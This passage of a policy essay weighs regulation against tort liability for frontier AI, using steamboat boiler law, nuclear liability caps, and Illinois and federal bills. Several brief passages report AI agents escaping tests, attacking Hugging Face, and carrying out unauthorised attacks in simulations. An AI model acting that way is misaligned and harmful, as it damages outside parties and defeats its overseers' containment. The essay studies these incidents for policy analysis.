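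Even an accurate test of a model's ability does not measure how much harm the model will do. For its test, AISI disabled the safeguards that ordinary users of the Astra models encounter. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other differences between Zero Energy and a real network. Software blocked some attacks automatically, but no security staff were watching for intruders, and a set-up error let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. On the other hand, real networks are often full of old equipment that Zero Energy lacked, and a human hacker guiding the model might have made it more effective.

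OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they attacked Hugging Face, so it already suspected that they were good at it. But it either didn't predict that they would attack a company outside the test or didn't act on that risk. Evaluators have begun to test for this kind of behaviour too. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

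Hacking is probably the easiest serious danger to test, because an evaluator can see whether the model broke into the target system. Nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce a pandemic virus, so evaluators have to test parts of the task instead. Users can also change an open model after the test. In October AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

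These errors matter more as thresholds cover more models. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 models are above a threshold and 3 are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would flag about five, roughly half of them dangerous. If the threshold later covered 235 models and still only 3 were dangerous, the same test would flag about 26, about nine in ten of them harmless.

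### What inspectors had to know about boilers

In the 1830s American officials faced a similar problem with steamboats, which were new and useful but sometimes deadly. On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded together near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers dead or missing. That year Congress required steamboat owners to have their boats inspected. Inspectors had to make sure that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but the act defined neither word. District judges, who mostly knew little about steam engines, chose the inspectors. Many people who did understand the engines were disqualified because they had a financial interest in building boats. Inspectors each used their own idea of what was safe, and boilers kept exploding.

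Engineers already knew more about boiler safety than the act required. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had run experiments, partly funded by the federal government, to find out why boilers burst. Congress wrote detailed standards in 1852, 33 days after at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson. The 1852 act listed the permitted boiler materials, limited the pressure, and required pilots and engineers to have licences. Inspectors also had to do a hydrostatic test, filling each boiler with water and raising the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks instead of exploding.

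The boiler test worked because it measured what killed people, and an inspector could see at once whether a boiler had passed. AI evaluators have no test as good. They have not agreed on what result in a test like Zero Energy would make a model too dangerous to release, and their tests have sometimes led to attacks on outsiders.

Knowing what to require was not enough without enforcement. In April 1865 a badly repaired boiler exploded on the *Sultana*, which was carrying more than 2,400 people, far more than it was built for. An estimated 1,700 or more died. The repair violated the 1852 act, but local officials had let the boat sail. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service with uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to limit passenger numbers. Getting that far took 33 years and a series of disasters, even though boilers changed slowly and kept failing in similar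 ways.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 went wrong in another way. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. This made some sense for heavy steam engines, but light motor cars had to obey the same limit until 1896. A compute threshold could likewise restrict ordinary models just because they are as large as the dangerous models of a few years earlier.

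### The regulator and the jury

Weil argues that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it knows how the model failed. Weil adds that both sides can call experts, and that a company expecting to pay damages would probably adopt any precaution clearly worth its cost, even without a rule requiring it. On this view, nuclear power is easier to regulate than AI because engineers already know how to make a reactor safe.

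Critics such as van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms, and the jury's extra information comes too late to prevent them.

The jury's advantage is also smaller in a negligence case than Weil's argument suggests. Jurors are supposed to judge a company by what it could have foreseen at the time, so they should not hold much of what they learn from the accident against it. In practice, hindsight bias tends to make people think an event was more predictable than it was. Weil's plan would let jurors use everything the failure revealed, but one near miss would still be poor evidence about whether the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was 0.02% or 2%.

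Regulators, like juries, can study an accident after it happens, and they can apply the lesson to every company at once. Weil instead compares a jury after a failure with a regulator before one. Congress passed the 1852 act almost eleven months before the officers of the *Henry Clay* went on trial for manslaughter. Weil's argument is strong where accidents are small and frequent, because waiting for the first few does little harm.

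A regulator can act on much weaker evidence when the possible harm is large. Suppose a precaution costs the industry $1 billion a year and, if it works, removes a 1% yearly chance of a disaster. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, the precaution saves at most $500 million a year and is not worth requiring. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a working precaution saves $10 billion a year, so it is worth requiring if it has more than a 10% chance of working. For a $10 trillion disaster, that threshold falls to 1%. This reasoning could justify almost any rule if someone imagined a large enough disaster, and the 1% yearly chance is a guess. It is safest to apply the reasoning to precautions that would cost little if requiring them turned out to be a mistake.

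### How much foresight each duty needs

| Duty | What officials must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Report incidents and keep records | Which kinds of event they want to hear about |
| Follow a published safety plan | Very little, because the developer chooses the precautions |
| Contain models during tests | That capable agents may get out |
| Run capability evaluations | Which dangers to test for, and how long to let a model try |
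| Pass a test before release | Which result is too dangerous, and how well the test predicts harm |
| Stay below a compute limit | How much compute a dangerous model will need, possibly years ahead |

Incident reporting requires the least foresight because the event has already happened. It can still fail if legislators define incidents by the disasters they expect, which is why OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under California's law. Legislators would have to predict less if they required reports of any loss of control. Requiring containment took real foresight before July 2026, but agents have now escaped from tests at several organisations, so a regulator can require it based on what has already happened.

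Compute thresholds are good enough for deciding which developers have to report or publish a plan. A developer wrongly included has some extra paperwork, and officials can add one they missed. If officials use a threshold to ban the training of certain models, the same mistakes could deprive the public of a useful medical model or allow a dangerous one to be trained.

Capability evaluations can likewise be useful before anybody agrees on a pass mark. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the December tests. Evidence that the attacks were possible was enough to justify that advice. A regulator deciding whether to let OpenAI offer GPT-6.2 Astra to the public would also have to estimate how many attackers could get round its safeguards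 and how much damage they would do, neither of which Zero Energy measured.

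## Whether regulation should replace liability or add to it

Suppose officials let OpenAI offer GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, and somebody uses it to shut down a power grid. The grid's customers sue, and OpenAI argues that the model passed every test the law required. Whether that defense protects OpenAI depends on how the law combines regulation with liability. Legislators can add regulation to existing liability, or they can offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for accepting oversight.

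### What a court makes of compliance

Breaking a safety rule counts heavily against a company in a negligence case, but obeying one helps it much less. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. Judges regard most safety rules as minimums because the officials who wrote them could not foresee every hazard.

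A legislature can make regulatory approval a defence to tort claims, as two Supreme Court cases show. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued the manufacturer over its warning label. Federal regulators had approved the label, but the Court upheld the award because Congress had not made approval a defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst inside him. Regulators had approved the catheter, and the medical device statute bars states from imposing "requirements" that differ from the federal ones. The Court held that tort duties are requirements, so the patient lost.

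Under California's SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework, so complying with the law would be weak evidence that a developer took care. Violating the framework would be stronger evidence of carelessness, because a plaintiff could point to a precaution the company had promised to take. This gives developers some reason to promise less. A rule with fixed contents, such as the EU's requirement to evaluate large models, doesn't create this problem.

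### A minimum standard backed by liability

Shavell's 1984 model of joint use assumes that companies differ in how dangerous they are and that the regulator cannot tell them apart, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but it deters too little because some companies cannot pay damages and others avoid being sued. The best policy is usually to set a lower standard than the regulator would choose without liability, and let the threat of lawsuits lead the more dangerous companies to take more care than it requires.

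Two hypothetical developers, one low-risk and one high-risk, can each do nothing, run a basic safety programme for $10 million or run a full one for $40 million. The low-risk developer's expected harm is $30 million with no programme, $10 million with the basic one and $2 million with the full one. The high-risk developer's expected harm is ten times as large in each case. Both expect to pay for only 40% of any harm they cause.

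| Policy | Low-risk developer | High-risk developer | Total cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No programme | Full | $90 million |
| Basic programme required, no liability | Basic | Basic | $130 million |
| Full programme required, no liability | Full | Full | $102 million |
| Basic programme required, with liability | Basic | Full | $80 million |
| Basic programme required, and compliance is a complete defence | Basic | Basic | $130 million |

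Without liability, a regulator would require the full programme from both the low-risk and the high-risk developer, although the low-risk developer doesn't need it. With liability, the regulator can require only the basic programme. The low-risk developer then runs it, which it would otherwise not have done, and the high-risk developer runs the full programme because that costs $30 million more but reduces its expected damages by $32 million.

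If compliance is a complete defence, a high-risk developer has no legal reason to do more than the regulatory minimum, so it stops there, and society does worse than it would with liability alone. The defence would do less damage if the regulator knew enough to set a different standard for each company, or if the minimum were already close to the best precaution available, but neither is likely for frontier AI soon.

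Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found another reason to combine regulation with liability in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). In their model, companies do not know how much care a court will demand. If the uncertainty is small, a company may take extra care, because spending a little more could free it from liability altogether. If the uncertainty is large, a company may take too little care, because spending a little more barely changes its chance of avoiding liability. A minimum standard corrects for too little care, and it too should be lower than a standard used alone. No court has yet decided what reasonable care means for a frontier developer, so the uncertainty is large. This reason for a minimum standard should weaken as courts decide cases.

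### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power is the best-known example of an industry that accepted strict oversight and received a limit on its liability. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would not cover the largest possible accidents, and companies would not build reactors without that coverage. Congress meant the act to be temporary but has kept renewing it, and in 2024 extended it for another 40 years.

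Money for victims comes in two layers. The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its large reactors, payable at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this second layer can add nearly $16 billion, for a total of around $16.3 billion.

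Nobody who built, supplied or ran an American nuclear plant owes anything beyond the limit. Congress has promised to consider further compensation after a larger accident, but it has not set any money aside, so victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. Japan's government expects compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster to exceed ¥9 trillion (about $60 billion), nearly four times the American limit.

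In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Only developers would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue and suppliers would not each need their own insurance. Developers would have to insure against these events, and their liability would be capped because no insurer can promise to pay an unlimited amount.

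Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules. Nuclear power offers some support for this. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates their plants. They had good reason to watch each other, because all of them could lose money and public support after an accident at one plant.

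Weil objects to the limit because it weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters, which are the main reason to worry about frontier AI. Suppose five developers form a pool, and each owes at most $20 billion after a disaster that any of them causes. OpenAI is considering a precaution that would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Under unlimited strict liability, the precaution is worth $500 million to OpenAI, which could pay for the whole disaster. In the pool, it is worth $20 million to OpenAI and $80 million to the other four members combined. Even if those members pressed OpenAI as hard as their own interests justified, the total incentive would be $100 million, a fifth of the incentive under unlimited liability.

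A limit of $20 billion does not reduce what a start-up worth $5 billion could lose, because it could never have paid more than $5 billion. The pool also gives four richer companies a reason to supervise the start-up. Limits on liability therefore weaken deterrence most at the companies that now have the most to lose.

Trout has also suggested restoring some of the incentive by having the government insure developers against losses too large for private insurers and charge them fees based on experts' estimates of the danger. A developer that made its models safer would pay less, even if the disaster never happened. This answers much of Weil's objection if the fees are accurate, but the experts would face the same estimation problem as Weil's juries.

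Limiting liability may do less harm in nuclear power than it seems to, because an operator needs a licence and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut its plant. An operator that causes an accident will probably also lose a very expensive reactor. An AI developer can keep selling its other models after an accident, and no American regulator licenses its training runs. Limiting AI developers' liability without also licensing them would leave out much of what keeps nuclear operators careful.

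### Private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight for frontier developers, unlike the mandatory oversight of nuclear operators. The government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models, but civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

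Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough and wants several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. The certifiers could also pass safety research between rival developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Because joining is optional, the system has to offer developers something better than ordinary liability.

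That is also its main weakness. Suppose the high-risk developer in the table fears only suits over misuse, and certification requires the full programme. Without certification, it expects to spend $40 million on the programme and $8 million on damages. Certification saves it the $8 million, so it joins. But if it expected to pay for only 20% of the harm instead of 40%, it would stay out, because the basic programme and the resulting lawsuits would cost $30 million in total, compared with $40 million for certification. The offer attracts only developers that already fear lawsuits, and they might have taken most of the precautions anyway.

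Once a developer has joined, how much care it takes depends on the certifier. Before certification, cutting back to the basic programme would save the high-risk developer $30 million but add $32 million in expected damages. Afterwards, the cut would cost it nothing unless the certifier noticed, and certifiers that compete for customers may not check carefully. To guard against such a race to the bottom, Ball's plan would let the government withdraw a certifier's authority and would remove protection from a developer that had been reckless or deceitful. The bargain strengthens deterrence if these safeguards work and the certifier requires more care than developers would have taken under the threat of lawsuits, and weakens it if the certifier requires less.

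The protection would not cover everything a model does. If a developer's own agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, as happened in July, the victim could still sue because no customer had misused the model. Ball's bargain would remove liability where developers have less control, which is also where Ramakrishnan finds it hardest to justify making them pay.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, borrows the idea of licensed private assessors but requires the largest developers to use them and does not protect those developers from lawsuits. It instead protects the assessors, who would risk little except losing their licences. But a developer with a lenient assessor would still be liable for its own carelessness, so the bill would weaken deterrence much less than shielding developers would.

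### The Illinois shield

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability in return for much less oversight. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026 (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*), and OpenAI's support became public in April (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026).

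Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model's risks at release. The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm had to occur either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through the model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human.

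These conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and security, and nobody had to judge whether it was adequate. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's code for general-purpose models, by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, or by complying with a similar law in another state. Large developers already had to publish frameworks and risk summaries in California. If Illinois had accepted California's law as similar enough, those developers would have gained the protection without doing anything new.

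The shield would also have had the odd effect of protecting developers from negligence claims once the damage was large enough. If a developer's ordinary carelessness let its agents do $900 million of damage, the victims could have sued for all of it, but at $1 billion they could have recovered nothing from the developer. SB 3444 would therefore have removed negligence liability even for very large harms that the leading developers could afford to pay for, leaving them liable only if plaintiffs could prove recklessness or intent. This would have weakened deterrence more than any other arrangement considered here.

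A defender of the bill could say that it gave developers a clear rule and a reason to publish their safety plans, but this argument is weaker now that California requires publication.

The bill went to a Senate committee on February 18, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) recorded no further progress that spring. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. A competing bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

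In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that annual outside audits become compulsory in 2028 and that private citizens cannot sue to enforce the law. Someone harmed by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and might use a missed or unfavorable audit as evidence. SB 315 therefore adds to liability, while the bill Illinois was considering five months earlier would have replaced it.

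### What Congress would leave to the states

Federal law can displace state law (pre-emption). Most tort law is state law, so a badly written federal AI statute could remove liability without replacing it. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress can pre-empt those laws, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have written two proposals for how it might do so.

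The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June 2026, would displace any state law that specifically targets the development of AI models. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, it would keep common-law remedies, generally applicable laws, and laws on how people use or deploy AI. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that product liability claims would survive and that the pre-emption would expire after three years, to force Congress to revisit the subject. The law firm McGuireWoods concludes in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that many of the legal risks businesses face when they use AI would not change.

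The draft would therefore have little effect on the chatbot death cases or a negligence suit over the Hugging Face attack. It could still block some proposals for stronger liability. A state statute of the kind Weil wants, imposing strict liability for training dangerous models, might count as a law that targets development, while the same rule from a state court would be more likely to survive as common law. A state version of Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence could be blocked for the same reason as the statute if it covered models under development.

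Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its pre-emption is so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written. The FRONTIER Act is a narrower bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The word "new" is a problem because California could argue that duties already in force are not new. The bill also appears to stop states from requiring approval before a developer trains or releases a model, at least where the purpose is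 to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill does not require such approval itself, so nobody in the United States would require it.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically target model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Generally applicable state laws | Kept | Kept if they do not target AI developers |
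| Common-law claims | Expressly kept | Not mentioned by name |
| Expiry of pre-emption | After three years | None |

Unlike the draft, the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention common-law claims. It lets states enforce "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, which should cover ordinary negligence and the nuisance and unfair competition laws that California is using against OpenAI. The omission might still matter, because a developer could cite *Riegel* to argue that a jury verdict for failing to warn people about a catastrophic risk imposes a new duty of disclosure. The plaintiff would have a good answer, since everyone who sells a dangerous product has a duty to warn, but a sentence in the bill preserving common-law claims would avoid the argument.

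The bill also leaves a gap for smaller companies. Its pre-emption covers anyone who builds an AI model, but its duties apply only above its compute and spending thresholds. A state could not require a safety plan from a company below those thresholds, even if the company had found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Liability would be the main deterrent left, and the company might be too small to pay for the harm.

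For the largest developers, the bill would probably make liability work better, because an outside assessor would look for dangers that developers avoid investigating for fear of lawsuits. The assessor's reports would be exempt from public-records requests, but the bill doesn't stop plaintiffs from seeking them in a lawsuit. A developer whose assessor had warned it about weak containment would find it very hard to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen an escape. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and sue for penalties, although a federal suit over the same violations would pause theirs.

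Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard and tougher oversight had become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).
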